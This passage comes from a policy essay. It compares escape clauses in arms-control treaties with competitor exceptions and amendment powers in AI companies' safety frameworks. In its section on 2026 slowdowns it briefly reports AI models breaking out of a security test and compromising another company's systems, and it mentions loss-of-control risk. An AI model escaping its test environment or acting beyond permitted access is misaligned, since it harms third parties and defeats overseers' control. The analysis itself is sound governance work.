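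These reservations were simpler than the naval clauses. They required no notice, consultation or finding by anyone else, and did not limit a response to the same kind or amount of weapon. The United States wrote a narrower reservation when it joined in 1975. According to ProCon's *Geneva Protocol 1925*, the country kept the right to respond to an enemy's breach with chemical weapons but not biological ones.

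In the Second World War, Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps, but neither side used gas on a large scale on European battlefields, though both held large stocks. Churchill warned in 1942 that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union, and Roosevelt promised in 1943 to retaliate but not to strike first.

The evidence that the reservations helped prevent gas warfare is weak. Roosevelt made his promise although the United States had not joined the Protocol and so needed no exception. German experts wrongly believed that the Allies also had nerve agents, many officers thought gas impractical, and armies were poorly prepared to fight in it. Fear of retaliation probably mattered, but a country can retaliate whether or not a treaty permits it.

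The right to retaliate with gas did little to protect countries that lacked the means to do so, which also suggests that military capacity mattered more than legal wording. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36 although both countries had joined the Protocol, and defended it as a reprisal for Ethiopian violations of other laws of war. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China.

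### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It did not let either side build such missiles to match a rival's. Either side could leave on much the same grounds as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but had to give six months' notice.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. It kept most of its evidence secret, but in November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher. The treaty allowed such tests for certain missiles not meant for use on land. Coats said Russia had then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres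 from a mobile launcher, and that the two kinds of test together gave it a banned weapon.

Russia said the missile's range was only 480 kilometres and displayed its launch container in January 2019. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could establish a missile's range by looking at it. Russia also accused the United States of violations, including the deployment in Romania of missile-defence launchers that it said could fire cruise missiles. America's NATO allies supported the charge against Russia, and the Dutch government said its own intelligence confirmed it.

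The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would withdraw from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It also suspended its obligations immediately, relying on a general rule that a serious breach by one party lets the other suspend a treaty, and Russia then did the same. Russia had the six-month notice period to destroy the missiles that the United States considered a breach and save the treaty, but did not. The treaty ended on August 2, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile of a kind the treaty had banned.

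American officials also argued for leaving because China, which had never joined the treaty, had built a large arsenal of missiles in the banned range. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member. China had broken no promise, and Russia could do nothing about China's missiles. If China was reason enough to leave, Russia had less to gain from returning to compliance, because the United States might have left anyway. How much each argument influenced the decision is still disputed.

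### Deterrence or permission

Supporters of these exceptions argue that they make signing possible and deter rivals from cheating. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. In June 1937 the United States was still offering to keep to 14-inch guns if the other main naval powers did, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*. It is unlikely to have accepted that limit unconditionally while Japan was free to build without limits.

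The evidence on deterrence is weaker. A State Department telegram records that Britain planned to ask Japan not to do anything that would lead others to invoke the escalator clause and bring down the whole treaty system, but Japan built the Yamato anyway. Japanese planners expected to gain from a competition to build larger battleships, partly because American ones had to fit through the Panama Canal. The threat to match a rival's buildup deters only a rival that expects to be worse off once others have matched it.

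Critics reply that such clauses let governments exceed treaty limits on suspicion alone. The naval record gives them a good deal of support. In 1936 governments invoked Article 21 without citing the shipbuilding that the article required as grounds, and in 1938 the United States used Article 25 despite Hull's doubts about the evidence. The American navy also had its own reasons to want larger ships. By late 1937 it was considering faster battleships, and its first sketches were for ships of just over 49,000 tons.

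But the critics' account fits the INF Treaty less well, since the United States stayed in it for almost five years after publicly accusing Russia of a violation. And in 1938, a stricter standard of proof would have kept British and American battleships at 35,000 tons while Japan built ships nearly twice that size.

### Verification

Suppose a tenth of rivals exceed a limit in any given year. Intelligence agencies accuse 80 percent of these cheats, but also 20 percent of the rivals that comply. Governments can ask an accused rival for an explanation. Assume cheats always refuse, and half of compliant rivals also refuse because they value secrecy. Inspectors also catch 80 percent of cheats, but wrongly accuse only 2 percent of compliant rivals.

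| Basis for responding | Chance that an accused rival is cheating | Chance that two compliant countries avoid any false accusation for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence reports | 31% | 11% |
| Reports followed by a refusal to explain | 47% | 35% |
| Inspections | 82% | 82% |

The middle row resembles Britain's reasoning in 1938. A rival's refusal to explain is evidence of guilt, but in this example the rival is still slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. Inspections also make deterrence work better, because a compliant rival can expect others to leave it alone. A rival has less reason to comply if others are likely to accuse it whatever it does.

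The naval treaty relied on declarations. Its members had to send one another details of each new warship at least four months before starting to build it, but nobody inspected the shipyards. The assurances Britain asked of Japan would have had the same weakness. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports that Britain wanted a statement that Japan was not building oversized ships, along with maximum figures for tonnage and guns. A false statement from Japan might have kept the other navies within their limits for longer.

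The INF Treaty had much stronger verification at first, with inspectors at missile bases and factories. These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so no inspectors were in place when the dispute over the 9M729 missile began. Inspectors might not have settled the dispute anyway, since measuring a missile's range requires information about its fuel, engine and flight tests.

Better verification can make a right to match less necessary. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has international inspectors, and its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use chemical weapons, even if an enemy does. Most countries have since withdrawn their reservations to the Geneva Protocol, according to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026). But the same words appear in the 1972 convention on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, so governments sometimes make an absolute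 promise without a way to check on one another. Both conventions still let a member leave with three months' notice.

Inspectors can usually go only where a government has agreed to admit them, and Japan in 1938 and China in 2019 had accepted neither the treaty limits nor any inspection. An exception for the actions of countries outside a treaty will therefore often depend on secret intelligence. If the exception has no cap, as in Article 25, one mistaken report can release a country from the limit altogether.

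## Competitor exceptions in AI safety frameworks

Several AI safety frameworks contain a competitor exception, a term that lets the company lower its own safeguards because a rival has weaker ones. Under the escalator clauses in naval treaties, a government that wanted to exceed a limit usually had to give the other parties notice and reasons. An AI company writes its framework alone and does not owe its rivals either one.

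The usual justification for a competitor exception is marginal risk, the risk an action adds compared with a stated baseline. Developers often use the harm someone could do without any AI model as the baseline. A competitor exception instead uses the harm someone could do with a rival's model. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from that model, a second model that offers the same help may add little danger.

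### From an emergency power to an ordinary clause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, had a very narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Even then, it would act only in consultation with governments. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), quotes the exception.

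In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a much broader clause. It applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, because the extra risk it caused "would be small". In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The May 2025 revision kept the clause.

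The 2023 exception, like the pilot's, allowed deviation from the rules to prevent a disaster. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic only had to judge that lowering its safeguards would add little harm, and did not have to claim that it would prevent any. A forecast about a rival's next model could also trigger the clause, whereas the 1936 naval treaty required that somebody had authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship.

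OpenAI had no such clause in its first framework, from 2023, and added one in April 2025. The framework rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. If another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own in that area, but only under these conditions:

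- It must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done.
- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must stay more protective than the rival and share information to validate this.

Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model it judged a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. At the time this was hypothetical. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model, Astra, was the company's first to reach the Critical level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the same framework, although it had said in August that it would revise it.

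In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but reserved the right to adjust a model's security level if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security. This is probably the most defensible kind of comparison, because this security protects a model's weights, the files needed to run it, and a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equivalent is free to download. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also seems to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding on security. It is less clear whether companies may use rivals' models to justify weaker safeguards of other kinds.

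Meta's February 2025 framework doesn't need a competitor exception because its risk threshold already depends on what else is available. A Meta model counts as a critical risk only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If a rival releases a model that could cause the same catastrophe, Meta's model may fall below the threshold, and the strictest safeguards would not apply. Microsoft and Amazon also measure what a model adds to the tools already available, which could include rivals' models.

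A careless rival could similarly make OpenAI's standard easier to meet without OpenAI using its exception. When OpenAI's internal safety advisory group considers whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it weighs is the "baseline risk from other deployments". A formal adjustment of the safeguards requires confirmation, public acknowledgement and safeguards that remain more protective than the rival's, but the framework does not repeat these conditions for the group's routine judgment.

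### The companies' argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) gives the fullest defence of taking rivals into account. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on many developers. If a careful one stops to improve its safeguards while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. OpenAI makes the more modest claim that a rival's unsafe release limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve.

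Restraint costs money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A rival that skips such monitoring can sell its service more cheaply or run more experiments. If criminals can avoid a safeguard by switching to that rival, the money might do more good elsewhere, such as helping hospitals and power companies fix their software.

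Other industries rarely accept this argument. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade its regulator to relax a safety measure because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art, whereas a competitor exception lets the required level of safety fall. The closest parallel may be research on dangerous viruses. One more laboratory working on a virus that others already have adds less risk than work on a new virus, but governments still regulate those laboratories strictly.

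The companies also assume that what one company does has no effect on the others. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the opposite. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that lowers its safeguards also weakens the pressure on everyone else, and so increases risk by more than its own share. The evidence is mostly his own account, and he has good reason to want it to be true. But Anthropic cannot easily claim both that its example changes the industry and that lowering its safeguards would make little difference.

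### What a company would have to establish

Williams and colleagues argue that a company can justify using the exception only if it shows that a rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. They doubt that companies can show any of this reliably.

Companies struggle to judge the capabilities of even their own models. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. It knows much less about a rival's model. Public descriptions may be incomplete or exaggerated, and different companies run different tests.

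A released AI model is easier to examine than a battleship in a closed Japanese dockyard, because a rival can buy access and test it, and companies have sometimes evaluated one another's models by agreement. But outside testers see the model and its safeguards together, so they may not be able to tell whether a model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen is well protected or lacks the knowledge. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a rival has not released, although OpenAI's clause covers unreleased models too.

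Comparing safeguards is harder still. Companies keep some of them secret, partly because a description would help people get around them. Others, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, aren't visible in the model's answers. Two companies may achieve the same protection by different methods, and neither has a well-established way to measure even its own protection. A company that sees only some of its rival's safeguards will tend to underrate the rival's protection.

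If a company judges each of the three points correctly 80 percent of the time, and its errors are unrelated, it will get all three right only 51 percent of the time. Its errors are also likely to be biased, because a company with a finished product has a reason to believe that its rival is both capable and careless, and both beliefs favour a release.

OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation improves on Anthropic's 2024 wording, which set no standard of proof. But the clause is self-judging, because OpenAI decides whether it has met the requirement. The trigger also depends on facts that outsiders would find even harder to check than OpenAI would. OpenAI promises to share information showing that it remains more protective than the rival, but does not say who will receive it or what happens if they disagree.

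### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Even if a company understood its rival perfectly, lowering its own safeguards could still raise the total risk. The size of the increase depends on the type of harm.

For misuse, the argument works if people who want to do harm know that the rival's model has weaker safeguards and can easily switch to it. Suppose a careless company stops 80 percent of misuse attempts on its model and a careful one stops 99 percent. If the careful company then lowers its safeguards until they stop 81 percent, it is still more protective than its rival.

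| Share of misusers who use the careful company's model | Successful attempts before | Successful attempts after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| 10% | 181 | 199 | 10% |
| 50% | 105 | 195 | 86% |

The companies' argument is correct in the top row, where everyone with bad intentions has already gone to the careless company, but it fails badly in the bottom row. A company would need to know which row it is in, and it has no practical way to survey the people concerned. Many of them may use whichever model they already know, and a famous product probably attracts more of them than an obscure one. Williams and colleagues add that a person may get further with two models than with either alone if the models have different strengths.

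The number of accidents depends on the number of users. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards seriously harms 5 in every million users, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice, while one with strong safeguards harms 1 in a million. The careless company has 10 million users and harms 50 of them. The careful one has 200 million and harms 200. If the careful company adopts its rival's standard, it will harm 1,000, and the total will rise from 250 to 1,050. The rival's conduct does not excuse this increase, because the additional victims were not using the rival's product.

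This objection is weaker against the clauses as written than it first seems, because the frameworks mainly cover catastrophic or severe harm, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Companies deal with most everyday accidents under other policies, and the objection matters more if they start to apply the same reasoning to those policies.

The argument for competitor exceptions looks weakest for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and nobody can stop it. If one poorly protected model has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, two such models with independent risks have a 1.99 percent chance, and ten have a 9.6 percent chance. The second company therefore almost doubles the danger. Its contribution is small only in the sense that 1 percent is small, which is equally true of the first company's. The models might also make each other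 more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

If a rival's model is already likely to cause a catastrophe by itself, an additional model adds much less risk. But the urgent task is then to stop the rival, which is roughly what Anthropic's 2023 exception was for.

### How small increases accumulate

If several companies use competitor exceptions one after another, and each use raises the total risk by 5 percent, each company could sincerely call its own increase small. But the increases compound, so a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would grow to 1.63 percent after ten uses (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) and to 2.65 percent after twenty.

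Each company compares its decision with current conditions, which include everything the other companies have already done. A fixed baseline would prevent this. If the companies could never raise total risk more than 10 percent above its original level, they could take one 5 percent step but not a second, which would bring the increase to 10.25 percent. But nobody is responsible for tracking the total. Williams and colleagues compare the process to a frog in slowly heating water. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned of "risk creep".

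Standards can also fall quickly. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it might work between two companies with the same clause, since each would have to remain stricter than the other. But one company without the clause can start a decline. Suppose five companies each stop 99 percent of misuse attempts, and the one without the clause drops to 80 percent. The other four would be allowed to drop to 81 percent, which lets through 19 times as many attempts as before. If the first company then dropped to 60 percent, the others could follow it to 61. The least careful developer would be setting the standard for all five, even though the other four had kept their promise to be more protective.

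The requirement not to raise overall risk meaningfully should stop this long before 61 percent. It is the more important condition, but also by far the hardest to check. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards ahead of the rival's means it would have to strengthen them again if the rival improved. But the clause has no expiry date, and OpenAI does not say what would happen if the rival withdrew its model.

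The law may hold companies back more than the frameworks do. A company that recognises a danger, installs a safeguard and later weakens it will find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. It also can't always defend itself by arguing that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues give the example of a man who worked in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have made him ill. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would not have saved him, yet some courts would hold all five liable. They raise this as a possibility for AI, not as settled law.

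### Traces of use

OpenAI has promised to acknowledge using its exception, so any open use should be easy to spot. When the company rated Astra as Critical, it announced stronger safeguards for the release. Anthropic stated in version 3.4 of its framework that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones race ahead, had not yet arisen.

However, the number of declared uses would poorly measure how much rivals' conduct affects safety decisions. A company with a threshold like Meta's never has to declare anything, because a rival's release changes whether the threshold applies. A company can also weigh a rival's model as one factor among many, as OpenAI's advisory group does, or quietly omit a safeguard it would otherwise have added. GATT members similarly avoided the formal escape clause and used routes with fewer requirements.

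### Restraint that depends on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unless its own safeguards were adequate, so it no longer needed an exception to that commitment. The policy now takes competitors into account in two other ways.

The first concerns how Anthropic justifies going ahead. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic may conclude that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, and defend its decision partly by arguing that its own contribution is limited. If so, the report must compare its models and safeguards with its rivals' and explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If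 the argument about its limited contribution plays a "major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who choose some of the directors, must both approve the report.

This places a real burden on Anthropic when it relies on a comparison with rivals, and a heavier one than its 2024 clause did. The directors and trustees will still depend largely on the company's own staff for information about rivals. Anthropic also decides whether the comparison played a major or minor role. The policy requires an outside review when a report covers a sufficiently advanced model and the public version leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. Relying on a comparison with rivals does not by itself require one.

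The other way is the reverse of an exception, with Anthropic promising restraint in Appendix A of the policy if certain things are true of its rivals. The two stronger promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises |
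|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it does |
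| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay covers the case that worries people most, in which Anthropic and a careless rival are close together at the frontier, because Anthropic is then not in the lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. Anthropic would still have to publish its risk assessment. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations that the appendix does not cover, but it does not promise to pause.

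One careless developer is enough to cancel the promise to match careful competitors. If there are four relevant competitors, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to show that its models are safe, the chance that all four can do so is only 41 percent. The promise to use a lead carefully lasts only as long as the lead. If Anthropic needs a year to make a model safe but has a lead of four months, the promise expires with eight months of work left.

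Appendix A also reverses the usual effect of doubt. Under an ordinary exception, a company stays bound by the rule unless it can prove that the exception applies. Under Appendix A, Anthropic is bound only once the evidence about its rivals is clear or strong, so it remains free while that evidence is uncertain. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies, and says it will then use its best judgment. Rivals who want Anthropic to slow down therefore have a reason to publish good evidence about their own safety, which is part of the appendix's purpose. But a rival that prefers secrecy, as Japan's navy did, can prevent the condition from being met by withholding that evidence.

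Anthropic activated part of the policy in November 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The summary does not identify which part, so it is not evidence that the promises in Appendix A have taken effect.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

Outside inspection would be the best way to satisfy conditions like these. Amodei (2026) proposed it in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as the first of three steps towards slower progress. Each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of continuous access its employees have. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes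 place inside banks.

Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its competitors did, and the evaluators had started work by November. The other steps require cooperation. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified.

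Embedded evaluators would address the main weakness of both competitor exceptions and Appendix A, which is that each company has to guess what the others are doing. However, each company would have to admit them. Evaluators at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI if they are free to report what they find, but Anthropic learns nothing about OpenAI until OpenAI admits evaluators too. Evaluators would also do little about a developer that refuses them, just as inspectors under the INF Treaty could never visit China's missile bases.

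The early responses were positive but lacked detail. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both reacted favourably. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by the leading companies and for government measures to change their incentives and help with monitoring. It promised concrete proposals on pacing later. Supporting a joint slowdown commits a company to little while nobody has agreed on what would start it.

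On September 29, 2026, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) was more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

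Companies have also slowed down without waiting for others. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a security test and compromised systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, without making either step conditional on what rivals did. On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN).

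These episodes weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for one company to hold back. They don't refute it, because both companies were among the leaders and could presumably accept a short delay. Some unilateral commitments are also very small. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise and considers it almost indescribably inadequate.

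### Antitrust law

The natural solution for companies that are willing to slow down only together is an agreement, but antitrust law makes one risky. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among the leading AI companies to delay their products would look much like a cartel limiting its output. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding among its members, rejecting the argument that price competition would lead to dangerous work.

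A company that decides on its own to delay a model faces much less legal risk than one that agrees on a delay with competitors, which may be one reason so many of these pledges are separate, conditional promises. But separate promises work poorly unless the companies can compare evidence and discuss timing, and those discussions are the most likely to lead to a lawsuit. Sharing methods for testing models is easier to defend than agreeing on release dates. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

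Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They argue that safety talks can go ahead under a suitable structure until the government takes charge. Their suspicion is reasonable. A slowdown favors whichever company is ahead, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei made his proposal. An exemption broad enough to cover release dates could also hide an agreement to keep prices high or new competitors out.

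Besides granting an exemption, a government could help by setting the safety standard or the speed limit itself. Companies would then be obeying a law and would not need to make a deal with their rivals. A careful company would also have less reason to ask for a competitor exception, because its domestic rivals would face the same rule.

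## Changing or dropping an AI safety commitment

A company that cannot meet the conditions of its own exception can rewrite the commitment instead. The power to amend a policy is in effect an exception with no trigger, because the company can use it at any time and for any reason. Peru and Panama needed new legislation to get around their fiscal escape clauses, whereas an AI company can amend a voluntary policy with only the approvals that the policy prescribes.

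An amendment also releases the company for longer. In the earlier worked example, an exception that costs 60 to use is worth an average of 8 a year to the party, while permanently removing the commitment would be worth 50 a year. Over ten years the difference is 420, so an amendment would have to cost about seven times as much as one use of the exception to deter the party from choosing it. In practice, amending is often easier than using the exception, because the company does not have to prove anything about a rival or an emergency.

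A policy that nobody could amend would be worse in other ways. When Anthropic wrote its first one in September 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks alone, and rules fixed in 2023 would have required tests for the wrong things. But a company uses the same procedure to correct a mistake and to retreat from a promise, and outsiders often cannot tell which it is doing.

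Two of Anthropic's smaller amendments to its safety policy may have been sensible, but each loosened a requirement at about the time it began to bind, and Anthropic did not have to invoke an exception for either. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 the company amended a footnote so that its stricter security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, and later that month it released the first model to which the standard applied. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards.

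### The February 2026 rewrite

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, describes the changes.

| Subject | Before | From version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall short of what a model needs | Anthropic pauses development and deployment | No commitment to pause |
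| Security against theft by state-backed attackers | Required at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that could do an entry-level Anthropic researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such threshold, though Anthropic recommends a similar argument to all developers at a higher one |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
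| Public reporting | Mostly about individual models | Regular Risk Reports on overall risk, and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic gave up promises about future models but did not lower any safeguard it already had in place. The promises it gave up were the ones likely to become burdensome.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) credits the old policy with some successes. The policy pushed the company to build better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the capability thresholds were much harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results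 were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. But uncertain results made a weak case for action, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for later models also looked impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

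Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. By Williams and Freund's account, he defended the change by saying that even the existing protections had taken a great deal of effort and that sufficient regulation looked unlikely. They also note that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers a very expensive safeguard or a pause. This is a serious drawback of strict commitments, and some pilots are reluctant to report trouble for a similar reason. It is also an argument for letting somebody else judge the threshold, which would have dealt with the incentive without removing the pause.

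### Whether the old promise was binding

Critics complained, with good reason, that Anthropic had made its commitment to pause look firmer than it was. The company had called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and in its note on the October 2024 revision it said it was "maintaining" this commitment. Individual employees had encouraged the same reading. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended policies of this type as "pauses done right".

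Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a "living document". The policy had also included a competitor exception since 2024, so the promise was conditional in principle. Williams and Freund accept that the exception existed, but say that many people took the commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Anthropic broke no procedural rule, because the policy allowed amendments. But readers can't tell from a general right to revise how firm any particular promise is, because that right applies equally to a footnote and to the central commitment. Some people chose to work for Anthropic or defended it in public partly because it had promised to pause, and the company could withdraw that promise without their consent.

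The reasons for the change would also be a weak excuse under the tests for force majeure, because Anthropic had foreseen the problem. It acknowledges that it expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and that it hoped governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them. It had made a promise it might be unable to keep unless others changed their behaviour, and they did not change enough.

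The timing is also awkward. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for entry-level research work, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold. The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same material as the explanation the threshold would have required. It also had reasons to rewrite the policy before a model clearly crossed the threshold, since the commercial pressure to rewrite it would have been greater afterward.

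Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it, with reservations. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind and which they had already thought unlikely. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that the risk it added was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise and say why. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that the company will not follow in practice.

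Their case against using the exception seems weaker than they suggest. Using it would have kept the commitment to pause in force for the next model and required Anthropic to acknowledge publicly what it was doing. The rewrite also did not remove the temptation to play down the added risk, since Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its own contribution is limited.

Williams and Freund worry that a Risk Report admitting to an unacceptable level of risk will not attract the scrutiny that a broken promise to pause would have. They also worry that other companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may follow its retreat without publishing similar reports.

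### Who can change a policy

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to log the differences. It can therefore drop a commitment on the same day it tells the public, whereas a country that wants to leave the landmine convention has to wait six months.

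Anthropic published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. Most of the revisions were minor, and some increased outside oversight. The revision procedure is the same whether a change tightens the policy or loosens it.

The trust gained several powers in this way. Since April 2026, it has been able to demand an outside review, and Anthropic has needed its approval for the choice of reviewers. The trust can itself declare that the public version of a report leaves out too much, which makes a review compulsory if the report covers a sufficiently advanced model. These powers are in addition to its say over reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals.

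The trust can refuse to approve such a report, but it has no veto over amendments. If the trustees refused, the board could consult them, delete the approval requirement and publish the new version the same day. That would be embarrassing, and the directors whom the trustees chose might resist it. The trust's power to choose directors is therefore a stronger protection than the text of the policy, but it too has limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock market filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

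Outside reviewers may comment too late to influence a decision. Anthropic sends them a report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The directors could approve the report before the comments arrive. Anthropic says it will try to move towards having the review finished before approval.

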